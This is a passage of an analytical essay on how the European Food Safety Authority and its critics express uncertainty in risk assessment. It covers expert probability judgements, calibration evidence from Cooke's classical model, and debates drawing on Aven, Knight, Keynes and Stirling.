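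Any calculation also leaves out some sources of uncertainty. In the example, the experts have not yet allowed for errors in the child's weight, the share of milk powder or the tolerable intake. They must also consider how well the formula describes reality. Benford and colleagues ask how far a model's result might be from the true value, rather than how probable it is that the model is correct, since no model is entirely correct. They find it hard to see how the experts could justify using a model if they can't answer that question.

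To reach the overall uncertainty, the experts can adjust the calculated figure by judgement, perhaps from "at most 10%" to "at most 20%". They can also quantify the additional uncertainties as a group and combine them with the earlier result by calculation, which is more rigorous but takes longer. The Guidance warns that people who start from a calculated figure tend to adjust it too little. The adjustment is also uncertain and seems to need its own adjustment, which threatens an infinite regress. EFSA tells its experts to consider how unsure they are of the adjustment, widen the range accordingly, and stop when the range expresses what they think the evidence supports. That is a reasonable place to stop, but the final figure then depends on judgement however careful the calculation was, so readers need to see how much the experts changed at this stage.

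### What the experts leave out of the number

EFSA accepts that experts will sometimes have to leave an uncertainty out of the probability. They may be unable to define the question, and Benford and colleagues call this kind of uncertainty "literally unquantifiable". Or they may understand the question but be unable to judge, even roughly, how much the uncertainty matters. Benford and colleagues note that some people call both kinds "deep" uncertainty, and that both are most likely in new or complex problems. The probability also cannot include possibilities that nobody has thought of.

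Under EFSA's rules, experts who have no evidence give no probability. This is a smaller concession to critics than it seems, because those experts cannot draw a scientific conclusion either, even in words. The rule also rarely applies, because experts usually have some evidence, such as results for a similar chemical. EFSA then expects them to give a probability range, which can be wide.

The experts must list every uncertainty they could not quantify. According to EFSA's *Reporting uncertainty analysis*, another part of the online tutorial, they should explain where each one arises, what causes it, why it is hard to quantify and what could reduce it. They may describe how it affects the conclusion but may not say by how much. EFSA therefore bans words for size, such as "minor", just as it bans calling an unquantified outcome "unlikely".

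The experts must also state what they have assumed about each omitted uncertainty. Their conclusion is then conditional, meaning it holds only if those assumptions are true. If they do not choose an assumption, readers will usually assume the uncertainty makes no difference. Benford and colleagues also ask the experts to consider whether a conditional conclusion is worth giving or whether to report the assessment as inconclusive.

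They cite the melamine statement to show how to report such a condition. EFSA's news release at the time said that adults would stay within the tolerable intake even in the worst case, as would children who ate average amounts. But children who ate a lot of the most contaminated chocolate, biscuits or milk toffee would exceed it, and those who ate both the chocolate and the biscuits could take in more than three times the limit. EFSA added that nobody knew whether such high exposures could occur in Europe. The Commission then had no evidence that contaminated products had entered the EU. EFSA did not call the scenario unlikely, as doing so would have reassured people without any basis.

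The statement would not have met all of the later rules, however. EFSA (2008) reported in its summary that the estimated exposure "does not raise concerns" for adults' health, and since 2018 experts have had to define such phrases or avoid them. The reassuring results also depended on the assumption that the tolerable intake was right. The Commission asked for a new assessment of that limit in 2009, and EFSA later lowered it.

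### How far the concessions narrow the claim

The melamine case is consistent with EFSA's headline claim, which is only about what is possible in principle. Whether any child in the EU was eating such contaminated chocolate in September 2008 is a well-defined question, because testing all the chocolate that children ate that month could have answered it. The experts lacked information and had only five days. With more time, they might have used trade records and tests on imported products to give at least a rough upper bound.

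But the concession matters a great deal to an official. A child in the worst-case scenario certainly exceeds the limit, so the probability that a child somewhere in Europe exceeds it in this way is the probability that the scenario occurs. Nobody could estimate that probability, so it could still be anywhere between 0 and 100%, even though the calculation of the child's intake was precise.

The same problem can arise when the conditional conclusion includes a probability. Suppose experts report a 10% probability of harm if a certain assumption is true, but can't say how likely the assumption is or how likely harm is if it is false. The overall probability of harm could then be anything from 0 to 100%. If they judged the assumption at least 80% likely, the overall probability would be at most 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 1, or 28%. So even a rough judgement about the assumption can turn a conditional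 conclusion into one that an official can use. This is a strong argument for EFSA's rule that experts should include as many uncertainties as they can.

When experts can't quantify some of the uncertainty, the official has to judge how large it is, a task EFSA wanted to give to experts. An official who left Chinese chocolate on sale in 2008 would have implicitly judged the high-exposure scenario to be improbable or tolerable. Benford and colleagues acknowledge this problem. The experts can only make sure the official knows what they left out and can choose whether to ignore it, pay for research or take precautions.

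The ban on words such as "unlikely" stops a panel that does not want to commit itself from calling an uncertainty unquantifiable and then describing it as small. The ban might also keep an expert from reporting a faint impression that something is improbable. This drawback seems minor, because the expert can still say "less than 50%" or give a wider range.

Officials also receive no new probability from routine work in which EFSA's experts follow a standardised procedure and find nothing unusual. The experts rely instead on a shared view that the procedure is cautious enough to underestimate the risk only rarely. EFSA wants them to check this with a full uncertainty analysis when they write or revise a procedure. But Benford and colleagues accept that this may take a lot of work for older, unchecked procedures, and they allow panels to keep using them unchanged until the relevant guidance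 is due for revision. Until then, an official may approve a product as safe although nobody has worked out the probability that the procedure underestimates the risk.

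## How accurate expert probabilities are and what a single number hides

An official has good reason to rely on a panel's probability only if the probabilities that experts give tend to match how often events happen, which is called calibration. About one in ten of the events that a well-calibrated expert calls 10% likely will happen. Researchers can't learn much about calibration from a single forecast, because even a perfectly calibrated expert will sometimes call an event 10% likely and see it happen. They therefore need many judgements on questions with known answers.

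### Scoring experts on test questions

One large collection of such judgements comes from the classical model, a method that Roger Cooke of Delft University of Technology introduced in the 1980s. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) describes the method. Each expert on a panel answers the questions the client cares about, which existing data cannot settle. The experts also answer test questions from the same field, whose answers they do not know but the analyst knows or will soon learn. For each quantity, they typically give a low, a middle and a high value. They should think the truth is equally likely to be above or below the middle value, with a 5% chance that it is below the low value and a 5% chance that it is above the high one, so the low and high values enclose a 90% range.

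Over ten test questions, a well-calibrated expert's ranges should miss the truth about once. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. If an expert's ranges miss four times, twice on each side, and the other six true values split evenly above and below the expert's middle values, the model's formula gives a score of about 0.10. With five misses, the score falls to about 0.01. Statisticians conventionally reject a hypothesis when the score is below 0.05, so an expert can miss four times as often as they should and still pass. Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, acknowledge that the formula is a poor approximation for so few questions and detects only large differences.

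Most experts fail even this lenient test. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) covers 49 panels since 2006, with 530 experts and 580 test questions. About three-quarters of the experts failed at the 5% level, compared with the one in twenty or so expected to fail if all of them had been well calibrated.

The usual fault is overconfidence. Nane and Cooke plotted 6,761 judgements from these panels and found that the true values piled up at the far ends of the experts' ranges or beyond them. Underconfidence was relatively rare. In their table for a 2018 panel on ice sheets, with 20 experts and 16 test questions, the truth lay outside the expert's 90% range in about 40% of the 320 judgements, instead of the expected 10%. The experts also tended to be wrong in the same direction. On one question, 18 of the 20 gave a probability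 of 5% or less to a value as high as the true one.

### Combining the experts

A panel can be much better calibrated than its members. Colson and Cooke report in *Expert Elicitation* that fewer than a third of the experts in 33 of these panels were statistically accurate. But the equally weighted average of the experts' probability distributions passes the 5% test in 32 of the 33 panels, according to the scores in Colson and Cooke's cross-validation paper. When overconfident experts disagree, averaging their narrow distributions produces a wider one.

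This works only if the analyst averages the experts' distributions rather than the end points of their ranges. Cooke and colleagues give the example of one expert whose range is 0 to 1 and another whose range is 10 to 11. Averaging the end points gives 5 to 6, which both experts consider very improbable. Averaging the distributions spreads the probability over 0 to 11. In the 33 panels, averaging the end points failed the 5% test 18 times.

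Averaging single best guesses is also risky. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, finds that experts' errors are "fat-tailed", meaning that enormous errors are common enough to distort an average however many people contribute to it. Adding experts makes such an average worse, but if the experts give probability distributions, a larger and more diverse panel is better calibrated. In the 49 panels, the plain average of the experts' middle values had a typical error 1.46 times as large as that of the middle value of their combined, equally weighted distribution. The result supports EFSA's policy of asking how far an estimate could be from the truth, since that information improves the estimate.

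The classical model goes further by giving better experts more weight. It multiplies each expert's calibration score by a score for how informative their ranges are, and gives no weight to experts whose calibration is below a cut-off. The second score is needed because anyone can be right nearly all the time by giving enormous ranges. To test whether the weights help on new questions, Colson and Cooke set them using 80% of the test questions and compared performance weighting with equal weighting on the other 20%, for every possible split. Performance weighting did better in 26 of 33 panels. Cooke and colleagues later found that it did better in 42 of 49, with a combined score typically 1.63 times that of equal weighting. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of a result that lopsided would be about one in five million.

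Performance weights improve precision but not calibration. On the held-out questions, the average calibration score was 0.43 with performance weights and 0.54 with equal weights, while a perfectly calibrated source would average 0.5. Colson and Cooke found that the performance-weighted distributions were about twice as informative, which corresponds roughly to a 90% range half as wide. An official therefore gets an answer that is about as trustworthy and much more useful. In one panel, however, the San Diego study, performance weights made the results worse however many questions the analysts used to set them.

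Cooke invented the method and helped to write much of the evidence for it, so tests by other people are useful. Robert Clemen, who first asked whether the advantage would hold on new questions, removed one question at a time from 14 older studies. Performance weighting did better in nine, which could easily have been luck. Colson and Cooke reply that this test is biased, because removing a question raises the weight of the experts who answered it badly. Their reply, which they illustrate with a coin-tossing example, seems right, but most of the favourable evidence still comes from the method's supporters.

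Differences between experts might also be due to luck. Cooke and colleagues tested this by shuffling the answers to each question among a panel's members, 1,000 times per panel. If the experts were interchangeable, the original panel's average calibration should have beaten 95% of its shuffled versions in two or three of the 49 cases. It did so in 20. Some experts are therefore better at judging uncertainty than others, although the researchers estimate that about a fifth of the panels may have had no real differences. Cooke writes in the magazine Resources that good forecasting does not correlate with citations or status, so a regulator can't identify the better experts by reputation.

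### Panels on food and ecology

Some of these panels worked on matters close to EFSA's. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention asked 48 experts how people catch food-borne illnesses, and included 14 test questions. In one that Cooke and colleagues describe, the experts had to estimate how many of the 11,277 raw ground beef samples that inspectors tested in 2016 were positive for *Salmonella*. The correct number was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, but the median of their combined distribution was close to 200, whether or not the experts were weighted by performance. One question proves little about a panel, but this one shows how a few very high estimates can distort a simple average.

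A panel of 11 experts judged whether Asian carp would establish themselves in Lake Erie. Colson and Cooke report that the panel's calibration score on 15 test questions was 0.31 with equal weights and 0.76 with performance weights, and that the performance-weighted distribution was about three times as informative. These figures overstate the benefit of performance weighting because the same questions were used to set the weights and test them. On held-out questions, the combined score for calibration and informativeness was still about twice as high with performance weights. A larger project for the World Health Organization involved 72 experts on 134 food-borne disease panels. Colson and Cooke left it out of their analysis because the panels shared too many members to count as independent tests.

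### What the test questions cannot show

Researchers use expert judgement because they lack the answers they want, and Colson and Cooke accept that the answers to the client's own questions rarely become known. Researchers can look up how many beef samples contained *Salmonella*, but if EFSA's experts conclude that an additive is very unlikely to raise the rate of a common cancer over forty years, quite possibly nobody will ever find out whether they were right.

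The studies therefore rely on the assumption that experts judge the unanswerable questions about as well as the answerable ones. This is plausible if both are about, say, contamination rates in the same kind of food, but less so if the test questions are about contamination and the regulatory question is about the effects of lifelong exposure to a new substance. Experts get little feedback on long-term effects, so they might be even more overconfident about them, but the data can't confirm this. The tests also support the general method more than any particular set of weights, because the weights can be unstable, as Cooke and colleagues point out. In the ice-sheet panel, eight experts received some weight in at least one split of the test questions, and seven of them went from no weight in one split to all of it in another.

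The questions also differ from many of EFSA's. Experts in these studies gave ranges for quantities, while EFSA often wants the probability that the answer to a yes-or-no question is yes. Checking experts' 90% ranges does not test their claims that something has a one-in-a-thousand chance, because scoring forecasts of rare events requires far more forecasts.

The studies also do not test how an ordinary EFSA panel usually reaches a probability, which is by discussion. Benford and colleagues warn that groups tend to be overconfident in judgements reached by consensus. They insist that consensus should not mean compromise, and that experts who still disagree should report it. The evidence supports this. If two experts with ranges of 0 to 1 and 10 to 11 settle on 5 to 6 to finish the meeting, they get the same result as the worst of the averaging methods. An official cannot use the good record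 of averaged distributions to judge a range negotiated in this way.

### EFSA's replies on subjectivity, bias and precision

Benford and colleagues answer the charge that subjective judgements are unscientific by arguing that science cannot do without them. Somebody has to choose the model, decide whether a study is reliable, and judge whether results from one country apply to the whole EU. Even a confidence interval covers only the errors that its statistical model allows for, so an expert has to decide whether to widen it.

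The statistician Anthony O'Hagan argues similarly in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation: Subjective but Scientific* (2019) that essentially every part of a scientific investigation requires judgement. He says this judgement is necessarily subjective, but that people should make it as carefully, objectively and scientifically as possible. Oakley's research web page, *Expert elicitation*, lists a 2004 paper he wrote with O'Hagan, "Probability is perfect, but we can't elicit it perfectly". The title separates two questions that critics often treat as one: whether probability is the right measure of uncertainty, and whether experts can report their probabilities well.

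O'Hagan and EFSA are right that a regulator cannot avoid subjectivity by refusing to use numbers, but unavoidable judgements can still be bad. Users of the classical model hold "scientific" judgements to a stricter standard by checking them against facts, and most individual experts fail the check. These results do not support critics who conclude that experts should go back to words. An expert who is overconfident in numbers has no obvious reason to become less so when writing "unlikely", and the overconfidence will be much harder to detect.

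EFSA responds to the charge of bias by saying that its elicitation methods are designed to counter known biases, such as anchoring (staying too close to the first number that comes to mind) and the influence of dominant group members. It also excludes experts with conflicts of interest from the discussion. These measures are sensible, but they may not succeed. The 49 panels were also structured exercises, run by analysts who knew about overconfidence, and three-quarters of the experts still failed. EFSA prescribes no single method, so a panel can report a probability even if none of its members has ever answered a test question.

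The reply about false precision is the weakest. Benford and colleagues tell experts who feel that their judgements are too precise to adjust them, and those who are unsure of a probability to give a range or widen it. This works for experts who know that they are unsure, but overconfident experts do not feel that their ranges are too narrow. They would need outside evidence to correct themselves, such as their score on ten test questions.

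### Two judgements of 50%

Terje Aven, a risk analyst at the University of Stavanger in Norway, supports using subjective probability but thinks EFSA has explained it badly and expects too much of it. In *Further reflections on EFSA's work on uncertainty in scientific assessments* (2021, first published online in 2017), he finds valuable advice in EFSA's guidance but also "several severe weaknesses". He wants EFSA to stop defining probability through bets and to pay more attention to risk and to the knowledge behind each probability.

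In the conference paper *Representing and expressing uncertainties and risk in a scientific context*, Aven (2019) objects to using bets to measure probability, because the price of a bet depends on people's values as well as their uncertainty. He prefers to compare an event's probability with the chance of drawing a red ball from an urn. The objection is correct but has little effect in practice, because Benford and colleagues also favour such comparisons, and an expert who uses them will give the number that Aven wants.

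His point about knowledge matters more. Suppose somebody has tossed a coin 10,000 times and got heads half the time. You give a 50% probability that the next toss will be heads. Now suppose a toxicologist has to judge whether an untested chemical damages DNA, and also says 50%, knowing that about half of the chemicals with a roughly similar structure do. For a single bet made now, the two probabilities would give you the same chance of winning. Yet most people would want to know which kind of 50% they were dealing with, as they do with Ellsberg's urn.

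A single probability doesn't show how much new evidence could change it or whether other experts would agree with it. Suppose a toxicologist gives a 50% probability that a chemical damages DNA, the same probability you would give a fair coin of landing heads. Another toss would hardly change your probability for the coin. But a test that detects 80% of the chemicals that damage DNA and wrongly flags 10% of the others would raise the toxicologist's probability to 89% if the result is positive and lower it to 18% if it is negative. An official who can wait for the test therefore has a reason to postpone the decision about the chemical, but would gain nothing by waiting for another toss. A second group of experts would also say 50% for the coin, but they might compare the chemical with a different set of similar substances and say 20%.

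Aven writes a probability as P(A | K), where A is the event and K is the background knowledge, including assumptions. He thinks an assessor can always assign such a probability but must also report how strong K is. One of his slides shows a probability below one in ten million that depends on an assumption. As with EFSA's conditional conclusions, doubt about the assumption can matter far more than the figure. If the assessor is only 99% sure that the assumption holds, the overall probability could be as high as about 1%, or 100,000 times the figure on the slide.

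### Rating the knowledge or widening the range

Aven's remedy is for assessors to rate the strength of the knowledge behind each probability as well as giving the probability itself. They consider how reasonable the assumptions are, how much reliable data exists, whether experts from different schools agree, how well anyone understands the processes involved, and how thoroughly assessors have examined these questions. He also wants them to check whether they have ignored an event only because they thought it improbable, and to ask outsiders to look for gaps. Under his rule, food counts as safe only if the probabilities of harm are low enough and the knowledge behind them is strong enough.

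In *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026) use a version of this scheme with three ratings: strong, moderate and weak. Decision-makers can use the rating to decide whether to collect more evidence before they act. Wilson and colleagues stress that "weak" is not a criticism of the assessors, who may have done excellent work with poor data. They also use probability ranges, which they explain with coin tosses. "Between 25% and 50%" means the event seems at least as likely as two heads in two tosses and at most as likely as one head in one toss.

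EFSA answers Aven's concern with probability ranges. Benford and colleagues let experts widen the range when the evidence is weaker or their own expertise is less relevant to the question. You would give 50% for the coin, while the toxicologist might give 20 to 80% for the chemical, so an official could see the difference without a separate rating.

Benford and colleagues have three objections to relying on ratings of evidence or agreement. New evidence sometimes reveals a problem that nobody had considered, so more evidence can leave experts less certain. Two experiments with the same amount and quality of evidence can produce confidence intervals of different widths. And a rating does not give officials the possible answers or their probabilities. They do recommend such ratings to help experts arrive at a probability.

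EFSA has the stronger argument about how to report the conclusion. An official who reads "a 3% probability of harm, weak knowledge" and has to keep the probability below 5% must guess how much to add for the weakness. Different officials will guess differently, which was EFSA's objection to expressing uncertainty in words. If the experts have already widened their range because the evidence was weak, an official who also adjusts for the rating will count the weakness twice. Wilson and colleagues report some consensus that a probability with a strength-of-knowledge judgement communicates better than one with other kinds of uncertainty judgement, though the work they cite for this is partly Aven's own.

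However, a range can express weak knowledge only if the experts recognise how weak it is, and the calibration studies give good reason to doubt that they will. A rating has the advantage that other people can check some of what goes into it. They can count the studies, see whether any lasted long enough, and ask whether anybody outside the panel looked for mistakes. Agreement among experts is a less reliable sign, since the 18 ice-sheet experts were wrong in the same direction. Aven's condition that the experts come from different schools may help, but they can still share an assumption.

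EFSA's and Aven's approaches are also closer than the phrase "severe weaknesses" suggests, because EFSA already requires its experts to describe their evidence and list the main sources of uncertainty. The approaches differ most when experts who have only two short studies put the probability of harm at 1 to 4% and the official's limit is 5%. The product is within the limit under EFSA's scheme, but Aven's rule would still allow the official to refuse to call it safe. EFSA's result would be defensible if the experts were well calibrated, because their range would already account for the thin evidence. But most of the experts in Cooke's panels gave ranges that were too narrow, so an official who knows nothing else about the experts should take the thin evidence as a warning that a well-calibrated range may extend above 5%. EFSA could reduce this doubt by scoring its own experts on test questions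 and publishing each panel's results.

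## The objection that some likelihoods cannot be known

Test questions can show how accurate an expert's probabilities are, but some critics hold that many of the questions regulators ask have no knowable likelihood. The idea goes back to 1921, when the American economist Frank Knight and the British economist John Maynard Keynes each published a book that separated uncertainty from calculable risk. They did so independently, according to Dimand (2021) in *Keynes, Knight, and Fundamental Uncertainty*. Andy Stirling of the University of Sussex later built on Knight's distinction to criticise how scientists advise governments, and EFSA replied to him in its 2018 opinion.

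### Knight on dice, fires and factories

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) distinguished three ways of arriving at a probability in order to explain why businesses make profits. A gambler can calculate the chance of rolling a six without rolling the die. Nobody can calculate from first principles how many houses will burn down, but an insurer can count past fires. A manufacturer considering enlarging a factory can do neither, because there are too few similar cases to count. The manufacturer has only an "estimate", for which Knight saw "no valid basis of any kind for classifying instances".

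Knight used "risk" for probabilities that people can calculate or count, and "uncertainty" for those they can only estimate. He drew this distinction to explain profit. A champagne maker doesn't know which bottles will burst but knows roughly how many will, and can add the loss to the price like the cost of labour. Pooling risks in this way removes nearly all the uncertainty about them, and Knight argued that profit comes from the uncertainty that nobody can pool.

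He insisted that people in the manufacturer's position do judge probabilities. They estimate how a venture will turn out and how likely they are to be right, and their actions depend on both. He also thought counting and estimating differed in degree, since people can nearly always find some basis for comparison. But he denied that an estimate measures anything outside the person's mind. He wrote that it was "meaningless and fatally misleading" to speak of an objective probability that a judgement is correct.

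Knight did see one way to check an estimate. People can compare the manufacturer's judgement with the same person's earlier judgements on all sorts of matters, instead of comparing the factory with other factories. He thought this worked only within narrow limits. Cooke's test questions formalise this check by grouping answers by expert, however different the questions are. A regulator can therefore get some statistical evidence about a unique estimate, provided the expert judges the new question about as well as the old ones.

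### Did Knight reject subjective probability?

Economists long took Knight to mean that people have probabilities under risk and none under uncertainty. LeRoy and Singell call this a misreading in *Knight on Risk and Uncertainty* (1987). In their view, Knight assumed that people always act as if they have subjective probabilities, and he used "uncertainty" to mean situations in which insurance markets collapse. These markets can collapse because insured people take less care, or because the people most likely to claim on insurance are the most eager to buy it. The psychologist Tim Rakow also finds subjective probabilities in Knight. In *Risk, uncertainty and prophet* (2010), he points out that Knight treated every case of economic uncertainty as a choice between a smaller reward expected with more confidence and a larger one expected with less.

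Langlois and Cosgel (1993), in *Frank Knight on Risk, Uncertainty, and the Firm*, think LeRoy and Singell are right about subjective probability but missed Knight's main point. A homeowner and an insurer agree on what "burns down" means, so they can write a contract about it. People starting a new kind of business may not be able to list the possible outcomes, and they have to imagine them before assigning them probabilities. On this reading, Knight's uncertainty is close to what Stirling calls ignorance.

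The reading fits some passages better than others. Knight explains that under uncertainty people cannot form a group of instances because the situation is "in a high degree unique", which describes a shortage of comparable cases. The manufacturer may know that the larger factory will make either a profit or a loss but have no similar factories to count.

SUERF's *radical uncertainty*, a note from a European forum for central bankers and financial economists, directly rejects LeRoy and Singell's view. It argues that Knight and Keynes did deny that people have consistent subjective probabilities, and that they were right, because rational people do not bet on most things. For example, it says that people widely expected a pandemic at some point, but that it makes no sense to ask how probable an outbreak in Wuhan in December 2019 was.

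Knight's text contradicts this reading, at least on whether people make probability judgements. The example is also weaker than it looks. Suppose somebody thinks a pandemic starts somewhere in the world about once in 30 years, or 360 months. Unless they have special information about that city and month, they should give a probability below 1 in 360 (about 0.3%). The question makes sense, although a health official would rather know the probability of a pandemic anywhere in the next ten years. An official also cannot decline to bet as a private person can, because leaving a product on the market exposes people to its risks just as approving it would.

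### Keynes on probabilities without numbers

Keynes went further than Knight in one respect. In his *Treatise on Probability*, he treated a probability as a logical relation between evidence and a conclusion, and he held that many such relations have no number and some cannot even be ranked. If the barometer is high but the clouds are black, he thought, a person setting out on a walk may have no rational basis for judging rain more likely than not, less likely than not, or as likely as not. In 1937 he wrote "we simply do not know" about the prospect of a European war and the price of copper twenty years ahead.

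Keynes's view is more compatible with EFSA's policy than it first appears. Zappia, in *Keynes's Treatise on Probability at 100 Years*, argues that people with non-numerical probabilities can be treated as if they had probability intervals. The walker might put the probability of rain between 30 and 70%. That range is consistent with all three of the answers Keynes considered, and EFSA would accept it as an approximate probability. Keynes's doubts are, however, an objection to Savage, whose axioms require a complete ranking and therefore a single number.

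### Stirling's four conditions

Stirling (2010), in *Keep it complex*, argues that experts too often treat every kind of incomplete knowledge as if it were risk. He separates four conditions in a two-by-two matrix, according to whether people have a sound basis for judging likelihoods and whether they have one for describing outcomes. The table gives examples from his writings and the methods he recommends.

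| Condition | Likelihoods | Outcomes | Example | Recommended methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | Known | Known | Road and airline accidents, familiar diseases | Conventional risk assessment |
| Uncertainty | In doubt | Known | A large release of radioactivity from a nuclear reactor | Separate optimistic and pessimistic interpretations, scenarios, sensitivity tests, decision rules |
| Ambiguity | Known | Disputed | Genetically modified crops, where advisers disagree about which benefits and harms to compare | Multicriteria mapping, scenario workshops, interactive modelling |
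| Ignorance | In doubt | Not all thought of | Damage to the ozone layer from chemicals that once seemed harmless | Reversible and flexible commitments, adaptable institutions, a diversity of approaches |

In a sensitivity test, analysts change one assumption at a time to see how much the result changes. The decision rules for uncertainty do not use probabilities. For example, an official may choose the option with the least bad worst case, or minimise regret, which means choosing the option that could never turn out much worse than the best alternative would have been.

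Stirling does not want to abolish risk assessment. He accepts that it can give officials important information about consumer products in normal use, for instance, though he warns that surprises can undermine it even there. His quarrel is with experts who give a probability when they have no sound basis for one. He does not set out a formal argument, but his case comes to this:

1. A probability is valid only where people can be confident that they have fully determined it.
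2. On many of the questions that regulators face, nobody can have that confidence, because different reasonable assumptions lead to very different answers.
3. Experts who give a single probability anyway have to choose among those assumptions, and officials don't see the answers the experts passed over.
4. Interested parties can influence the choice, and officials who see only one answer become overconfident and miss early warnings.
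5. Therefore, on such questions, experts should present the competing answers, each with its assumptions, instead of one probability.

The condition on when a probability is valid comes from Stirling's later essay, *Politics in the language of uncertainty*. Anyone who accepts subjective probability will reject it, because on their view a probability describes what somebody knows, which a person can always describe. But Stirling's conclusion doesn't depend on the condition, so his evidence about how experts use numbers matters more. However probability is defined, experts have a reason not to give a single number if it hides reasonable alternatives and makes officials overconfident.

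### Energy costs and nuclear accidents

In his 2010 article, Stirling summarises 63 studies of the economic costs of the damage that energy technologies do to health and the environment. Governments use such studies to find the least harmful technology. Many of the studies gave very narrow uncertainty ranges or none, yet their results differed by many orders of magnitude. The ranges overlapped so much that they could support almost any ranking of the technologies, so people could claim a scientific basis for almost any policy.

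The disagreement among the 63 studies is strong evidence that individual studies overstated their precision. It agrees with Cooke's finding that most experts give ranges that are too narrow. But an assessor who had read all 63 could use that disagreement to give a range wide enough to cover the credible ones, and an official who saw that range would not mistake any one study for the truth.

Overlapping ranges also do not prove that the technologies cannot be ranked. Suppose, with invented figures, that one technology causes 20 deaths per unit of electricity and another causes 1. Economists value a death at anywhere from 0.1 million to 10 million euros. The first technology then costs between 2 million and 200 million euros per unit and the second between 0.1 million and 10 million, so the ranges overlap. Yet the first always costs 20 times as much, because the same value of a death applies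 to both. The real studies surely differ in many other ways, so this example does not show that their rankings are sound. But an assessor has to ask why the estimates differ before concluding that the answer is unknown. Some of the differences probably come from choices about which kinds of damage to count and how to price them, which depend on values as much as on likelihoods.

Stirling's later essay gives another example, from nuclear power. For years, regulators used models that put the risk of a large release of radioactivity below one in a million per reactor-year. Then one reactor at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima melted down. Stirling puts the actual rate so far at more than one per 4,000 reactor-years. At that rate, the world's roughly 400 reactors would have a major release about every ten years.

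Four releases at that rate imply about 16,000 reactor-years of experience. If the models had been right, the chance of even one release in that time would have been about 1.6%. The three Fukushima meltdowns could be counted as one accident, because the tsunami of 2011 caused them all. The rate would then be about one in 8,000 reactor-years, which is still 125 times the models' upper limit.

The nuclear record is strong evidence against the models, but it is odd evidence that the likelihood of an accident cannot be known. Stirling shows that the models' estimate was wrong by comparing it with a better one, which he also uses to form an expectation about future accidents. He calls this expectation crude and adds that the actual uncertainties remain "quite literally incalculable". That is true of the exact risk at any particular reactor, but a crude estimate was enough to expose an error of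 more than a hundredfold.

The regulators' mistake was to report a model's output as though the model could not be wrong. EFSA's rules require experts to ask how far a model's result might be from the truth. If a panel before Chernobyl had given a 5% probability that the real rate was one in 4,000, it would have had to report an average risk of at least one in 80,000, more than twelve times the models' limit. It is unclear whether a panel of nuclear engineers would have admitted that much doubt.

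### Outcomes that depend on behaviour

In a 1992 article, the sociologist Brian Wynne gave a further reason why some likelihoods are hard to know, which he called indeterminacy. The harm from a technology often depends on how people and institutions will behave. This is not yet settled when experts assess the technology, and more laboratory work will not settle it.

A pesticide may be safe for farm workers who wear gloves and a mask, but whether they wear them depends on the heat, the price of the equipment, the employer and the chance of an inspection. It may also depend on the assessment itself, because workers who hear that officials consider the product safe may take less care. AIER, an American economic research institute, quotes a passage in which Knight made a similar point about business. He wrote that nobody can anticipate the results of human activity, and that calculating their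 probability is "impossible and meaningless".

Suppose the pesticide harms 1% of the workers who use the equipment and 30% of those who do not. If 95% of workers use the equipment, the pesticide harms about 2.5% of all workers. If only 20% use it, the pesticide harms about 24%. An expert who assumes that everyone follows the label will report 1% and may not notice the assumption. This is the most useful part of Wynne's criticism, because a toxicologist who knows the chemical well may know very little about farms.

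Experts can still give probabilities despite this indeterminacy, one for each policy under consideration, such as approval with inspections and approval without them. They can consult people who know how farm workers behave. If they still cannot judge how many workers will wear the equipment, they can report how the harm depends on that number. Benford and colleagues recognise that some unquantified uncertainties concern things officials can influence, such as the uptake and enforcement of particular practices. If officials learn that enforcement makes the difference between 2.5% and 24%, they have reason to enforce the rules even if nobody can predict what farm workers will do without enforcement.

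### EFSA's reply

Benford and colleagues reply to Stirling that writers who follow Knight tend to assume a frequentist view of probability and to believe that people can quantify uncertainty only after listing every possibility. Subjective probability requires neither a known frequency nor a complete list. For example, an expert can give the probability that a pest will spread without assigning a probability to each way it might fail to spread.

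They also quote Knight against his followers. Just after separating risk from uncertainty, he wrote that people could also call them "objective" and "subjective" probability. The quotation is accurate, and the rest of his book supports it. Anyone who cites Knight to show that subjective probabilities don't exist under uncertainty has misread him. But in the same paragraph he calls such uncertainty unmeasurable. He thought that business people had subjective probabilities and acted on them, but also that many people had little idea how much their own opinions were worth. Knight therefore supports EFSA's weak claim, that an expert can state a probability, but not the strong claim that officials should rely on it.

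In EFSA's other main reply, Benford and colleagues argue that the matrix's four conditions describe single sources of uncertainty, not whole assessments. An assessment of a new pesticide may include well-measured residues, a doubtful extrapolation from rats to people, a dispute about what counts as damage to wildlife, and effects that nobody has thought of. Labelling the whole assessment "uncertain" and giving up on probability would discard what the experts know about the residues. Benford and colleagues add that trying to quantify each source is a practical way to find out which ones the experts cannot quantify.

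That is good advice, and Stirling could accept most of it, since he writes that the four conditions occur in various combinations. But sorting the sources does not always make the conclusion more certain. If the extrapolation from rats could change the risk estimate a thousandfold, measuring residues precisely will not make the overall risk much clearer.

Stirling does not appear to have answered the 2018 opinion by name. His later essay, which the STEPS Centre published under its 2019 theme of uncertainty, does not mention EFSA but attacks "so-called 'uncertainty analysis'" for insisting on confident probabilities. He objects that people present such numbers as objective when they always contain a hidden subjective element. He also asks, if "uncertainty" becomes a number, what word remains for a lack of confidence in the numbers.

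EFSA can answer both complaints. Its experts say openly that their probabilities are subjective, and they can widen the range when they lack confidence. Stirling begins the essay by describing uncertainty as a state of knowledge rather than a condition of the world, as EFSA does. His criticism applies to the nuclear regulators and to many of the energy studies, but it would apply to an EFSA panel only if the panel broke its own rules.

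### A poorly supported number or an admission of ignorance

Much of the dispute is therefore about words. Stirling keeps "probability" for cases where people know the odds, while EFSA uses it for any stated degree of expectation. Suppose a panel tells an official that the probability of harm is about 5% on one reasonable assumption and 40% on another. Stirling would call this a plural answer and EFSA an approximate probability, but the official gets the same information either way.

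The real disagreement is over whether an expert who has very little to go on should give a number or say that the likelihood is unknown. A range tells the official at least as much as "unknown", which amounts to a range from 0 to 100%, and it tells them more if the expert can honestly rule anything out. An expert who says "unknown" can also never be wrong, so nobody can learn from experience how good their judgement is. Interested parties are then free to supply their own numbers, as when a manufacturer treats "unknown" as "no evidence of harm" or a campaigner treats it as a warning.

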